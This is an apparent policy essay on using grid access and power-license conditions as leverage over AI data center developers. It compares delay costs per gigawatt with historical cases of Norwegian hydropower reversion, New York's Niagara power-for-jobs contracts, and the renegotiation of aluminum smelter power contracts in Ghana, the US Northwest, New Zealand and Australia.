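For an AI company, waiting for power is much more expensive than overpaying for it. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. A capital recovery factor converts these sums into annual costs. It is the fraction of an investment that the owner must earn each year to get the money back, with a return, before the asset wears out or becomes obsolete. Epoch AI's model uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. If a finished site stands idle for a year, the owner loses

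$30 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 ≈ $9 billion

The cost of an idle year depends on the cost of construction, for which estimates vary. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. With the same split between hardware and buildings, an idle year would cost between $7 billion and $12 billion. Lost revenue could be higher still, about $17 billion at half the quoted B200 rent.

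Few companies would leave their chips idle for the whole year. A developer that knows its connection will be late can postpone the chip order or install the chips at another site, and memory shortages mean that someone will want them. If only the buildings stand idle, the loss is about $1.8 billion. A year's delay therefore probably costs between $1.8 billion and $9 billion per gigawatt, and the less warning the company has, the higher the cost.

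Ignoring interest, a company facing the $9 billion loss could pay an extra $254 per MWh over five years of operation for an early connection and still break even. Its power price would then be about four times the usual one. If only the buildings were at risk, it could pay an extra $51. A discount of $20 per MWh, which might persuade a smelter owner to build overseas, would save the AI site about $140 million a year. Even on the lowest estimate, a year's delay costs as much as that discount would save in about 13 years.

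### Evidence from companies' choices

AI companies pay more than smelters can. At the conference where she gave Alcoa's range, Beerman said data centers were paying more than $100 per MWh. She didn't think they were competing directly with Alcoa's existing smelters, but she expected any new smelter to struggle to compete with them. Gallucci also reports that Microsoft and other technology companies have signaled that they would pay over $100 per MWh for power from nuclear and gas plants. Part of that premium may be for low-carbon or unusually steady supply rather than for getting power quickly.

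Paying $100 per megawatt-hour instead of $40 would cost Epoch AI's model site an extra $425 million a year, or 5 percent of its total costs. A 600,000-ton smelter uses slightly more electricity, so the same increase would cost it about $500 million, or 30 percent of what its metal sells for at the London price. Century announced its new smelter in March 2024 and still had no power contract almost two years later. Estibill Zalaquett and colleagues find that data centers also accept shorter contracts than smelters, which need long ones to justify the investment. They also find that utilities increasingly prefer customers who pay more and commit for less time. Some smelter owners have sold their sites to data center developers.

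Miners have responded by contracting to supply AI data centers. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that mining companies including Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed multibillion-dollar agreements, with Hut 8's contracts worth $26.6 billion. These companies already had large sites with power, and they have concluded that AI customers will pay more for that power than they can earn by mining with it.

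The strongest claim about speed comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that developers care far more about how soon a site can get power than about the price of power or access to land. The paper's main example is xAI's data center in Memphis, where the company rented mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the grid, although their electricity cost much more per unit than power from a large plant. This is only one company, and CSIS wants the government to expand power supply faster, but xAI's decision matches what the delay calculation predicts.

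Developers sometimes accept a longer wait for power to get a better location. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, but developers keep expanding there because they want its fiber networks and short distances to users. Training depends less on these advantages, and CSIS finds that developers of training sites are looking for new regions where they can get power sooner. A government that delays connections can therefore probably redirect a training site more easily than a site that answers users' questions.

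Different industries respond to different government tools. A tariff can attract smelters and miners or drive them away. A higher tariff for data centers, like Québec's, will raise money from AI companies but is unlikely to change many of their plans. To influence those plans, a government has to decide how many megawatts a company gets and when.

### Where price could still matter

When two sites offer the same amount of power on the same date, a developer should take the cheaper one, since a saving of $140 million a year is worth having. This gives regions with cheap power some advantage, but only if they can deliver it as quickly as their rivals.

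Short spikes in the wholesale price could also influence how much power AI companies use, perhaps more than researchers have assumed. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Barrier to Bridge* that the grid's usual financial incentives are far too small to interrupt a frontier training run. Programs that pay customers to use less power when the grid is strained typically offer $30 to $50 per kW each year, or at most $50 million a year for a 1 GW site. They say the same of wholesale prices, because regulators cap them near $5,000 per MWh. Their argument holds for a training run whose delay would hold up a major product. For ordinary rented computing, though, $5,000 is slightly more than a B200 earns from a MWh. An owner who bought power at that price and owed no penalty for interrupting customers would do better to switch off for a few hours.

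Operators of older chips can pay less for electricity. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual deals in October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, an H100 that needs 1.4 kW earns $1,957 per MWh. IFP put the cost of building a data center at about $45,000 per H100 in 2024, or $1.28 an hour over four years. Subtracting that cost leaves a break-even power price of about $1,040 per MWh, before staff, maintenance and interest. If customers rent the chip only 70 percent of the time and it draws full power throughout, the break-even price drops to about $450, still more than five times the power price Epoch AI assumes.

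The businesses most exposed to power prices are probably those that rent chips to serve openly available models. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition may keep their margins low. At Epoch AI's price, electricity costs about 12 cents per H100-hour, or 4 percent of the rent. If the electricity price doubled and the chip's owner passed on the whole increase, a company with a 5 percent margin would lose most of its profit. It could raise its own prices if all its rivals faced the same increase, but a tariff in one region would give it a reason to rent elsewhere. Bashir and colleagues note that some of this work, such as transcribing video or summarizing documents, can wait without much harm to users, which makes it easier to shift to a cheaper place or time. A tariff could therefore change where the cheapest AI services run without moving frontier training.

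Even here, a shortage of megawatts may matter more than the price of electricity. At the quoted rents, a B200 brings in more than twice as much revenue per MWh as an H100. An owner who can't get a bigger grid connection therefore has a good reason to replace H100s that are still profitable, and a higher tariff would add little to that incentive.

If demand for AI collapsed, an early grid connection would be worth much less to AI companies, and so would a government's power to grant one. Revenue from computing can fall quickly. Hashprice, which measures bitcoin miners' revenue per unit of computing power, dropped 61 percent between October 2025 and December 2026. A site like Epoch AI's would stop covering its full costs if the rent for a B200 fell below about $2.40 an hour. Companies would then keep running the chips they already had, because power costs only 17 cents of that $2.40, but they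 would stop building new sites. Halving the electricity price would save only 8 cents an hour, too little to make up for a collapse in rents.

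## Electrochemical plants and conditions written into power licenses

Norway and New York State have both made companies accept public obligations in return for hydropower. Norway required private owners to hand over their waterfalls and power stations when a license expired, and New York requires factories to keep a promised number of jobs. Both arrangements have lasted for decades, largely because companies agreed to the terms before they spent money that depended on the power. Neither government was trying to control a dangerous technology, so the cases are better evidence about how to make a condition last than about what an AI condition should contain.

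### Why the factories went to the waterfalls

Around 1900, electrochemical plants used electric furnaces to make calcium carbide (a source of acetylene gas for lamps) from lime and coke, and silicon carbide, an abrasive, from sand and coke. They also made chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde used an electric arc to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air, the first step in making their nitrogen fertilizer.

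These processes needed a lot of power, and power was expensive to move. The share that a line loses as heat is roughly

share lost = power sent × line resistance ÷ voltage²

If the same line carries the same power at a tenth of the voltage, it loses a hundred times as large a share of that power. Early lines ran at low voltages by modern standards, so their owners had to buy a lot of copper or accept heavy losses. Coke, lime and salt could travel by rail or ship, and air was available everywhere, so companies built their factories beside the waterfalls.

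The Adams power station at Niagara Falls opened in 1895. According to Parlato (2026), in *Niagara Falls Built the Modern World on Its Power*, the industries that followed included aluminum, abrasives, chlorine, carbide and graphite, and the companies included Alcoa, Carborundum, Union Carbide and Hooker. Parlato wants a data center to be built there next.

Eyde's company, Norsk Hydro, dates from 1905. It made fertilizer at Notodden and then built a much larger complex at Rjukan, a remote valley where it had to supply the town as well as the factory. Its Vemork power station at Rjukan opened in 1911 and was then the largest in the world. The station's capacity of about 108 MW would be roughly enough for one 100 MW data center today.

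### Norway's license laws

Norwegian rivers belonged to whoever owned the land beneath them, so an investor could buy a waterfall. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2007) reports that investment surged in the early 1900s and that most of the buyers were foreign because little money was available in Norway. Parliament responded with three rounds of legislation.

| Year | Who the law covered | What it changed |
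|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Foreign private investors, and all limited companies, Norwegian or foreign | Buyers of waterfalls needed a license |
| 1909 | Foreign individuals, and both foreign and Norwegian companies | Waterfall and power plant went to the state, without payment, when the license ended |
| 1917 | Norwegian individuals as well | The same rule applied to every private buyer |

Norwegians call this transfer *hjemfall*, or reversion. In the version of the 1917 law in force in 2007, a private buyer needed a license for any waterfall that could produce more than 4,000 natural horsepower, or about 3 MW. The license lasted up to 60 years. When it expired, the state took the power station and its dams, land, machinery and workers' housing. The transfer did not include the factory that used the electricity, so a manufacturer could keep its factory but lose control of its power supply. If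 the waterfall was sold before then, the original expiry date still applied.

Reversion cost investors little at the start. If a plant earns a steady income forever, losing it after *n* years reduces its present value by a fraction of

1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

where *r* is the return the investor requires. At 8 percent a year, a 60-year limit removes only 1 percent of the plant's value, and at 5 percent a year it removes about 5 percent. The cost grows as the end approaches. With 25 years left, an investor who requires 8 percent would value the plant about 15 percent below an identical one with no time limit, and with 10 years left, 46 percent below. Norway therefore obtained a valuable right for a later generation at a price that the first investors would barely have noticed. The drawback is that an owner near the end of a license has little reason to modernize.

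The early timing also protected the law in court. Norway's constitution requires compensation when the state takes property, and in 1918 an owner challenged reversion before the Supreme Court, which upheld the 1909 law by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the owner had accepted reversion as a condition of the license, so the state was not expropriating anything. That argument would have been much harder to make if the owner had built the plant without such a condition.

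Licenses could also require the owner to supply power to the surrounding municipalities, originally to benefit people near the waterfall. This "concession power" became valuable enough to trade. Narvik municipality sold its entitlement to the company Narvik Energi, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2011), which enforces European single-market rules in Norway, opened a formal investigation into whether the sale involved unlawful state aid.

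### Did investment continue?

Norsk Hydro kept building after the 1909 law, opening Vemork in 1911 and adding a second large station at Rjukan within a few years. But it had started work at both Notodden and Rjukan before the law, and a company with a half-finished power station would probably have completed it anyway. Its choice of those sites is therefore not evidence of whether reversion deters investors.

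The national figures are also ambiguous. According to the EFTA Court, Norway's hydropower stations could produce about 119 TWh in an average year, so the license laws did not stop the country from developing its rivers. However, public bodies, which did not face reversion, owned about 88 percent of that capacity, and reversion applied to only about 7 percent. Some private companies did accept the terms. Reversion may have discouraged others, or public owners may have wanted the best sites for themselves.

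Norway enforced the reversion condition when licenses expired. By 2004 the state had taken over waterfalls and plants in about ten ordinary reversions and then sold or leased them, usually to a public company. In four of these cases the buyer or tenant was the original license holder. Another ten cases were "early reversions", an option Parliament added in 1969 that let a company with fewer than 25 years left on its license give up its rights at once and get them back on new terms. In all ten, the original license holder kept using the plant, as a tenant in the first five cases and as a buyer in the other five. Reversion therefore often led to a new deal with the same company, but the state entered the negotiations with a legal right to the plant.

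### The 2007 ruling

In 2007, Norway lost a case over reversion because it had exempted public owners. Companies with at least two-thirds Norwegian public ownership got licenses with no time limit, while all other buyers, including all foreign ones, got licenses for at most 60 years. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which brought the case, accepted that a state could make reversion a condition of a license if it did not discriminate. The EFTA Court ruled the unequal treatment unlawful because it put foreign investors at a particular disadvantage.

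Norway had argued that public ownership helped secure the energy supply and protect the environment. The court replied that, until the transfer took place, reversion gave the state no control it did not already have as a regulator. In a crisis, for example, the authorities could already give orders to every power producer, public or private. The same objection would apply to a data center license that let the state take over the site in 20 years, because the takeover right would do nothing to control the AI models the owner trained in the meantime.

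Under the judgment, Norway could keep reversion if it made public ownership a consistent principle and stopped deciding case by case whether private owners could return. Within seven weeks the government issued a decree that maintained reversion and kept the country's energy resources in public hands, according to the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *The right of reversion* (2007). The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2010) closed its follow-up case three years later. A European government that attached AI conditions only to foreign developers, or exempted a national champion, could expect a similar challenge, because the court relied on European Union case law about the same freedoms to invest and set up businesses.

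### Niagara's power for local industry

New York's system began with a rockslide that destroyed the Schoellkopf power station at Niagara Falls in June 1956. The station supplied local factories, and its loss put tens of thousands of jobs in danger, according to Water Power Magazine. The following year Congress passed the Niagara Redevelopment Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 85-159*, 1957), which ordered federal regulators to license the New York Power Authority (NYPA), a state-owned company, to build and run a replacement.

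Congress set license conditions on who would get the electricity. NYPA had to give public bodies and nonprofit cooperatives first claim on half of it, mainly for the benefit of households and farms, and make as much as a fifth of that half available to neighboring states. From the rest, NYPA had to reserve 445 MW for the industries that had bought power from the old station, or their successors, at prices as close as possible to what they had paid. Schoellkopf's owner, Niagara Mohawk, would resell this "replacement power". In exchange, it had to surrender its own license and give up any claim for lost water rights, although it could still seek compensation for physical property and land. These terms were in place before construction started in 1958.

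According to a memo by the Business Council of New York State, an employers' lobby, the federal reservation of 445 MW for industry would lapse once NYPA had repaid the original construction bonds, on January 1, 2006. State law kept the power local. A 2005 amendment required NYPA to negotiate renewals of at least five years for expiring replacement power contracts, and allowed it to consider whether each company had kept its promises. FERC relicensed the project in its *Order on Offer of Settlement and Issuing New License* (2007), which gives the project's capacity as 2,755.5 MW.

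*Powers and duties of authority* (New York State Senate, 2025) lists the criteria NYPA must consider when a business applies for this power, which include the number of jobs, jobs per unit of power, wages, the amount of investment and the effect on other electricity customers. Contracts must allow NYPA to withdraw some or all of the power if the company falls short on employment, investment or power use. NYPA must then offer the withdrawn power to businesses within 30 miles of the Niagara project. This helps make the threat of withdrawal credible, because the region can still benefit from the power after a company loses it.

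### How New York enforces the promises

Each company reports its jobs, investment and power use once a year. If it delivers less than 90 percent of what it promised on any of the three, NYPA can reduce the company's power allocation in proportion. Under a proportional rule, a factory allocated 1,000 kW that kept 70 of 100 promised jobs would drop to 700 kW. NYPA can also suspend service or end the contract. An outside firm audits a random selection of the reports. Under the *Job and usage requirements* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, NYPA must make allowances for short-term problems such as a recession or a factory refit.

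The New York Power Authority (2019) reviewed 110 customers' performance in 2018. Together they held 770 MW, and 19 missed at least one commitment.

| Commitment missed | Customers | Staff recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | Reduce the allocation and the job commitment |
| Jobs | 5 | Reduce the job commitment only |
| Power use | 3 | Reduce the allocation and adjust the job commitment |
| Jobs and investment | 1 | Adjust both commitments only |
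| Jobs or power use | 8 | No action |

Only five of the 19 were to lose any power, and the board approved the recommendations unanimously. Six others had their promises adjusted but kept all their power. NYPA's staff described this as a deliberate choice to consider each company's circumstances. Two of the companies that faced no action had used less power because they had automated a process and become more efficient.

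The customers as a group had promised 30,386 jobs and reported 42,979, or 141 percent of the commitment. That may owe as much to modest promises as to the threat of losing power. Enforcement has remained mild. The New York Power Authority (2025) dealt with 43 shortfalls from 2024, of which 21 were in jobs, 17 in power use and five in investment. It cut the allocation or adjusted the commitment in 14 cases and took no action in the other 29. At the same meeting the board awarded 210 kW to a sugar company and 380 kW to a plastics manufacturer. The authority is used to negotiating over amounts like these, which would run a few hundred AI chips.

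Job commitments would work badly for data centers. The 2018 contracts averaged about 39 promised jobs per megawatt, and at that rate a 1 GW data center would have to employ 39,000 people. *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes a study by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, which looked at 11 data centers that received cheap NYPA power and tax exemptions. They had created 298 jobs, at a public cost of about $1.08 million per job. They paid $12.88 per MWh for power, while the average household in the state paid $244. Household bills usually include more of the cost of local wires, so the gap probably overstates the subsidy, but the discount is still large. The report came out during the state's one-year moratorium on new data centers.

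Some data centers get their power through ReCharge New York, a separate statewide program that also offers cheap power, up to 910 MW in total, in return for jobs and investment. *Assembly Republicans seek disclosure of NYPA power discounts for data centers* (2026) reports that state legislators have asked NYPA to reveal what these customers pay. The legislators argue that nobody can judge whether the public is getting a fair return without knowing the size of the discount. The public would have similar trouble judging an AI safety condition if the government kept both the terms and the inspection results secret.

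### Why governments should set conditions early

A company will accept a condition if building on the government's terms still beats its best alternative:

value of building here − cost of the condition ≥ value of the best alternative

Before construction, a company may be able to choose a good site elsewhere, but once it has built, its best alternative may be worth little more than the scrap value of the equipment. A government that waits until then can therefore demand more. Investors know this, so they may stay away, insist on a contract that rules out new demands, or ask for a higher return to cover the risk. If the government states its terms at the start, the company can include their cost in its plans and has less reason to fear later demands.

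If a government's grid can connect an AI site a year earlier than any rival's, the government could impose conditions that cost the company as much as a year's delay, probably $1.8 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt, before the company had a financial reason to leave. That amount would easily cover inspectors, audits and monitoring equipment. It might not be enough to make a company share its most valuable secrets or let an outsider veto a training run.

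Norway and Niagara also had good waterfalls, which the companies wanted and could not easily find elsewhere. In 1906 a factory had to be close to the waterfall that powered it, whereas AI companies have many more places to choose from. A shortage of grid capacity gives governments some of the same leverage, but only while getting a grid connection takes just as long elsewhere. Cheap power, which NYPA offers its customers, would not persuade AI companies to accept many conditions.

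Governments have missed the chance to set initial terms for the largest AI sites now running, but most of the capacity that companies have announced does not exist yet. Norway's experience suggests that delay has lasting effects. Private waterfalls that were in use before the reversion rules remained exempt a century later unless the owner sold to another private buyer. Delay may matter less for AI, because chips wear out or become obsolete in three to seven years and owners often want more power when they replace them. A government could attach new conditions to the larger connection. NYPA has done something similar when renewing contracts. The contracts it negotiated in 2010 included annual investment commitments, and most customers moved to another new contract in 2019.

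AI differs most from the older industries in how hard it is to check compliance. NYPA can count employees and read an electricity meter, and Norway only had to know when a license expired. Some AI conditions are about as easy to check, such as who owns a site, how many chips it holds and whether the main switch works. Finding out whether a developer is training a dangerous model is harder, because inspectors need access to the computers and must understand what is running on them.

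The checks would also have to happen sooner. NYPA reviewed its customers' 2018 performance in September 2019 and their 2024 performance in December 2025. A late review does little harm when a factory falls ten jobs short, because it can hire ten people the following year. But an AI company could start and finish a 90-day training run and release the model before an annual review began.

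## Aluminum smelters and the bargaining over long power contracts

A government that gets good terms before a factory opens may not be able to keep them. Aluminum smelter owners and host governments have renegotiated power contracts for decades, and the results depend on which side would lose less by walking away. Ghana won a much higher price for its power in 1985, but owners in New Zealand and Australia have since obtained cheaper power or public money by threatening to close their smelters. AI companies would find that threat harder to use because their data centers employ few people, but they could take most of their equipment with them if they left.

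### Why dams and smelters need each other

A hydroelectric dam is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner has to repay large loans whether or not anyone buys the electricity. In a thinly populated region, much of the output may have no buyer for years. A smelter solves this problem because it uses a nearly constant amount of power day and night. Tomago, Australia's largest smelter, makes up to 590,000 tons of aluminum a year, using about 940 MW on average.

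The smelter's owner depends just as heavily on the dam. Smelters make aluminum in long rows of cells called potlines. The molten salt and metal in the cells start to freeze if the current stops for a few hours. The Portland smelter in the Australian state of Victoria lost power for more than five hours in December 2016 and had to cut production. The owner also needs decades of cheap power to recover the cost of construction, so the two sides usually sign a 20- or 30-year contract before the smelter opens.

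These contracts must also settle who loses money when aluminum is cheap. Some hosts link the power price to the metal price, which helps the smelter survive bad years at the host's expense. Victoria did this for the Portland smelter in the 1980s, which cost the state more than A$2 billion over 20 years by one estimate.

### Two ways the bargain can shift

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on multinational companies. Before a project starts, nobody knows whether it will succeed, and the host country needs foreign money and expertise, so it offers generous terms. Once the project is working, the risk has passed and the company can't take its mine or factory away. The original terms now look too generous, and the host country demands terms that favor it more.

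On the earlier estimates, a company would build a smelter only if power cost less than about $48 per MWh, but it would keep an existing one open at up to about $96. Once the smelter was built, the host could therefore raise the price by about $48 per MWh before the owner would do better to close it. For a smelter making 600,000 tons a year, the host would gain about $400 million annually.

The bargain can also shift the other way, because the host has come to depend on the plant. Closing it would put people out of work, often in a town with few other employers, and the government might lose the next election. The lowest price the host would accept is then

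lowest acceptable price = price other buyers would pay − (yearly cost of closure to the host ÷ MWh the smelter uses each year)

If closure would cost a government $250 million a year, and the smelter uses 8.4 million MWh a year, the government should be willing to sell it power for $30 per MWh less than anyone else would pay. The owner can get that discount only if the threat to close is believable. The threat is most believable when the contract is about to expire, the plant is old and the owner has other smelters.

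### Ghana: the host wins, then inherits the plant

Ghana wanted the Akosombo dam on the Volta River to help it industrialize, but the World Bank and other lenders wanted a large customer to commit first. That customer was the Volta Aluminum Company (VALCO), in which the American company Kaiser Aluminum owned a 90 percent stake. VALCO agreed to buy power for 30 years at $2.63 per MWh, so the electricity for a ton of aluminum cost less than $50. Its smelter opened in 1967 at Tema, on the coast.

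The terms favored Kaiser because in the early 1960s it could have built its smelter elsewhere, whereas Ghana could not finance the dam without a buyer for its power. Kaiser's smelter, VALCO, even used imported alumina, although Ghana has its own bauxite, the ore used to make alumina.

By the early 1980s, oil shocks had made electricity far more valuable, and Ghana's other customers needed more of it. Then a drought drained much of the reservoir, and the state company that ran the dam cut off VALCO's supply. Jerry Rawlings's government was already pressing for new terms, and in 1985 the two sides agreed on a base price of $17 per MWh, more than six times the original. At VALCO's full capacity of 200,000 tons a year, the increase was worth at least $40 million annually.

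The 1985 deal fits Vernon's account well. Kaiser had a working smelter it could not move, and even at $17 power was cheap enough for the plant to be worth running. Ghana had borne the loss for the previous 18 years, selling most of its largest power station's output for very little.

Kaiser's position improved again as the plant aged. A host government can raise the power price for a smelter that is already built, but it can't make the owner invest in the next one. VALCO closed completely in May 2003 after Kaiser and Ghana's government failed to agree on a power price, and Kaiser, by then bankrupt, sold its share to the government. The smelter reopened in 2006, closed again in 2007 and restarted in 2011 at about a fifth of its capacity. It was still running at that level in 2022, and a 2023 estimate put the cost of modernizing it at $600 million or more. Ghana now owns all of VALCO and bears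 its losses.

### The Pacific Northwest: smelters that earned more by stopping

The US government built dams on the Columbia River that produced far more power than the region's residents could use. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells this power, charged smelters very low prices. According to *Spin Control*, an opinion column in The Spokesman-Review, smelters paid less than households did. The region eventually had ten smelters, which together could use roughly 3,000 MW.

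The region's utilities started five nuclear plants in Washington State, ran far over budget and abandoned four. Bonneville had to help pay the debts, and it raised the smelters' power price from about $3 per MWh in the late 1970s to more than $20 by the mid-1980s. As in Ghana, the owners mostly paid, because the smelters were already built. In return for firm supply, they also let Bonneville interrupt part of their load when it ran short of power.

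In 2000 and 2001 a drought and California's electricity crisis drove wholesale prices across the western United States to hundreds of dollars per MWh. Some smelters still had contracts at about $23, along with the right to resell power they did not use. At a resale price of $250, the electricity for one ton of aluminum brought a profit of almost $3,200:

14 MWh × ($250 − $23) ≈ $3,200

A ton of aluminum sold for only about $1,500, and smelters still had to buy the alumina to make it. Kaiser shut its smelter at Mead, near Spokane, at the end of 2000 and resold the power. Bonneville also paid smelters to stay closed so it would not have to buy expensive electricity for them. Some owners used part of the money to keep paying their workers.

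The owners could profit by walking away, but Bonneville was bound until the contracts expired. Its other customers bore much of the cost through a wholesale rate increase of more than 40 percent in October 2001. Workers lost more in the long run, since most of the smelters never fully reopened and none operates today. Cheaper power abroad was at most part of the reason for the closures. The Spokesman-Review attributes them to cheaper power in places such as Ghana, but Kaiser's smelter there closed two and a half years after Mead.

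Paying smelters to stop made sense because electricity was worth far more to other users during the shortage than it was as aluminum. But the contracts gave the smelters' owners most of the gain from shutting down. Bonneville could have kept more of it by agreeing in advance what it would pay them to cut their electricity use.

### New Zealand: repeated threats, then a price for leaving

In 1960 the company behind New Zealand's only aluminum smelter, at Tiwai Point in the far south, agreed to build a power station at Lake Manapouri as well. The company backed out in 1963, and the government built the station instead, taking on the risk. The smelter opened in 1971 and now uses about 570 MW, or 13 percent of the country's electricity. The mining company Rio Tinto owned most of the smelter during the disputes that followed.

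Rio Tinto threatened to close the Tiwai Point smelter in 2013 and received 30 million New Zealand dollars (NZ$) from the government. According to Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS Sign Long Term Contracts* (2024), Rio Tinto announced a review of the smelter in October 2019 and gave notice in July 2020 that it would end its power contract in August 2021. In January 2021 it accepted a new contract from Meridian, the smelter's main supplier, that ran to the end of 2024.

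The new price was reportedly NZ$35 per MWh, down from NZ$55. If it applied to the smelter's whole load, the cut saved the smelter about NZ$100 million a year. The threat to close was credible partly because the smelter was losing money. Meridian also had a poor alternative, since the power lines leading north could not carry all the electricity that closure would have freed. Southland, the surrounding region, stood to lose about 1,000 jobs at the smelter and another 1,600 that depended on it.

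Other electricity customers paid for part of the discount. The Electricity Authority, the national regulator, explains in its *Clearance application* (2024) that a very low price for one large user can make power scarcer and raise prices for everyone else. In 2022 it introduced an urgent rule against this, which it later made permanent. According to its *Inefficient price discrimination in very large electricity contracts*, a generator may carry out a very large contract only if the deal is worth more than its alternatives or if the buyer can resell unused power. A buyer who can resell electricity has a reason to give it up whenever someone else values it more. The regulator approved the smelter's contract with another supplier, Mercury, on that basis.

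Meridian's bargaining position had improved by 2024, because the grid company had upgraded the lines north. The new contract between Meridian and the smelter has four main parts:

| Term | What the parties agreed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Volume and length | 377 MW from 2025, until the end of 2044 |
| Early exit | Two years' notice, from the end of 2032 at the earliest, and an irrevocable payment of NZ$180 million |
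| Guarantees | NZ$235 million for the first ten years, then NZ$180 million |
| Paid reductions | Cuts of 25, 50, 100 or 185 MW when Meridian asks for them |

The exit payment equals about NZ$55 for every MWh in a year of contracted supply, or roughly a year's power bill at the pre-2021 price. Rio Tinto can still threaten to close the smelter, but closing now has a known cost and cannot happen before the end of 2034. Meridian did not publish the power price, so outsiders can't tell how large a discount it gave for this security.

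The smelter receives an annual fee for being available to cut its electricity use, plus a payment for each actual reduction. Half of the annual fee depends on the smelter complying when Meridian requests a cut. Meridian can request the largest cut only four times in 20 years. The smelter usually takes 25 days to reduce its load by 185 MW and 200 days to restore it, so the arrangement is insurance against dry years and would not help in a sudden emergency.

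Meridian used it almost immediately. New Zealand's hydro lakes ran low in the winter of 2024, and the smelter reached the full 185 MW reduction by August 9, sooner than planned. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS agree further 20MW reduction* (2024) reports that the two companies then added another 20 MW, bringing the total cut to 205 MW from August 23 to September 10. The smelter cut its power use as Bonneville's customers had in 2001, but at prices both sides had agreed before the shortage. In 2026 its owner announced that it would restart an idle potline with 50 MW from a new wind farm.

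### Australia: three rescues in seven months

Rio Tinto also has a stake in three Australian smelters whose cheap power contracts were ending. Between March and October 2026, governments promised A$4.7 billion to keep all three open.

| Smelter | Public support | Direct jobs | Support per job per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyne, Queensland | A$2 billion over 10 years | 1,000 | A$200,000 |
| Tomago, New South Wales | A$2.5 billion over 10 years | 1,000 | A$250,000 |
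| Bell Bay, Tasmania | A$200 million, with a five-year power deal | 550 | A$73,000 |

The job figures exclude suppliers and other local businesses. At Tomago, governments count another 5,000 jobs that depend on the smelter.

The Tomago smelter shows how a government can weaken its own bargaining position. Rio Tinto warned in October 2025 that the smelter might close when its contract expired at the end of 2028, according to Xinhua's *Australian PM announces bailout deal for major aluminum smelter* (2026). Two months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese visited the site and promised the workers his support. After that, he could hardly let the plant close over price. Wood wrote in *Government reveals taxpayer-funded deal to keep Australia’s largest aluminium smelter open* that a federal rescue had seemed politically inevitable.

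Aluminum prices were high when the governments settled, with the trade publication Argus reporting $3,307 a ton the day before the Tomago announcement in August 2026. The smelter's product was selling well, but the owners were threatening to close the plant because they could not find power after 2028 at a price they would accept. If the whole A$2.5 billion went toward lowering that price, it would cut it by about A$30 per MWh.

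The Prime Minister of Australia's *$2.5 billion investment in the Hunter's future* lists what the governments got in return: A$1.1 billion of investment by the smelter, a program to reduce its power use when the grid is short, and payments to the federal government when aluminum prices are high. Tomago Aluminium (2026) says about A$1 billion of the investment will go to equipment upgrades, major maintenance and similar work. The owners would probably have had to do much of this work anyway to run the plant until 2038.

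In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* that day, a journalist asked whether any economic modeling supported the deal. Industry minister Tim Ayres described its benefits without naming a study. New South Wales Premier Chris Minns argued that the deal was worth paying for because nobody could rebuild Tomago from scratch, although Vernon expected that fact to give the host power over the owner.

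Queensland's deal for Boyne has stricter terms. Rio Tinto will underwrite almost A$7.5 billion of new generation and transmission, according to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *$2 billion investment to secure Queensland's industrial future*. Under the Australian Government's *Low-Carbon Aluminium Credit for the Boyne Smelter* (2026), the federal half of the subsidy pays the smelter a credit for each unit of certified green electricity it uses from 2030, up to a total of A$1 billion. The smelter claims the money each quarter after using the power, and once a year officials compare the payments with actual use and recover any excess. This condition is easier to enforce than a threat to cut off supply because the government only has to withhold a payment.

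Each rescue also made it harder for governments to refuse the next one. Argus reports that Tasmania's premier, Jeremy Rockliff, called for similar federal help for Bell Bay the day before the Tomago announcement. Rio Tinto and the state-owned generator Hydro Tasmania had been arguing for months over a gap of A$60 million a year, or about A$23 per MWh. Tasmania had already extended the old contract by 12 months in December 2025.

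The two governments settled in October 2026 with A$200 million and a new power contract, as The Queenslander's *Aluminium smelter’s future secured in $200m lifeline* (2026) reports. The parties had wanted a ten-year contract but agreed on five. The shorter term limits what the public can lose if aluminum prices fall, but lets Rio Tinto threaten to close again in about 2031.

In all three cases, Rio Tinto could walk away more easily than the governments could. Taxpayers took on most of the cost of keeping the smelters open, but the owners accepted some obligations that a simple subsidy would not have included.

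### An AI company next door to the smelter

Tasmania is a useful place to compare the two industries because Firmus Technologies, an AI company, wants to build beside the Bell Bay smelter. Its three planned sites in the state would together need at least 444 MW, according to a question the Greens politician Bayley (2026) put to the energy minister in *Firmus AI Data Centre*. The smelter uses about 300 MW on average.

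During the dispute over Bell Bay, Tasmania had a possible new buyer for all the smelter's power. Pulse Tasmania's *Labor claim Bell Bay smelter power ‘sacrificed’ for AI factories* reports an opposition claim that Firmus's co-chief executive, Oliver Curtis, had called the local smelters "end-of-life" and said their electricity might become available. Rockliff denied that the government was sacrificing the smelter and said Tasmania could have both industries. The state helped pay to keep the smelter open even with a richer customer waiting, which suggests that it cared more about the jobs than the power price.

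Curtis described the company's position to a committee at a closed hearing, whose transcript is the Parliament of Tasmania's *JSC* (2026). Firmus's first site has a three-year contract for up to 104 MW, represents an investment of about $3 billion, and will employ roughly 50 people permanently. Combined with the earlier estimates for other sites, these figures give a rough comparison:

| | Aluminum smelter | AI data center |
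|---|---|---|
| Investment per MW | $4 million to $5 million | $29 million (Firmus) to $44 million (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Permanent jobs per MW | 1.1 (Tomago) to 1.8 (Bell Bay) | 0.5 (Firmus) |
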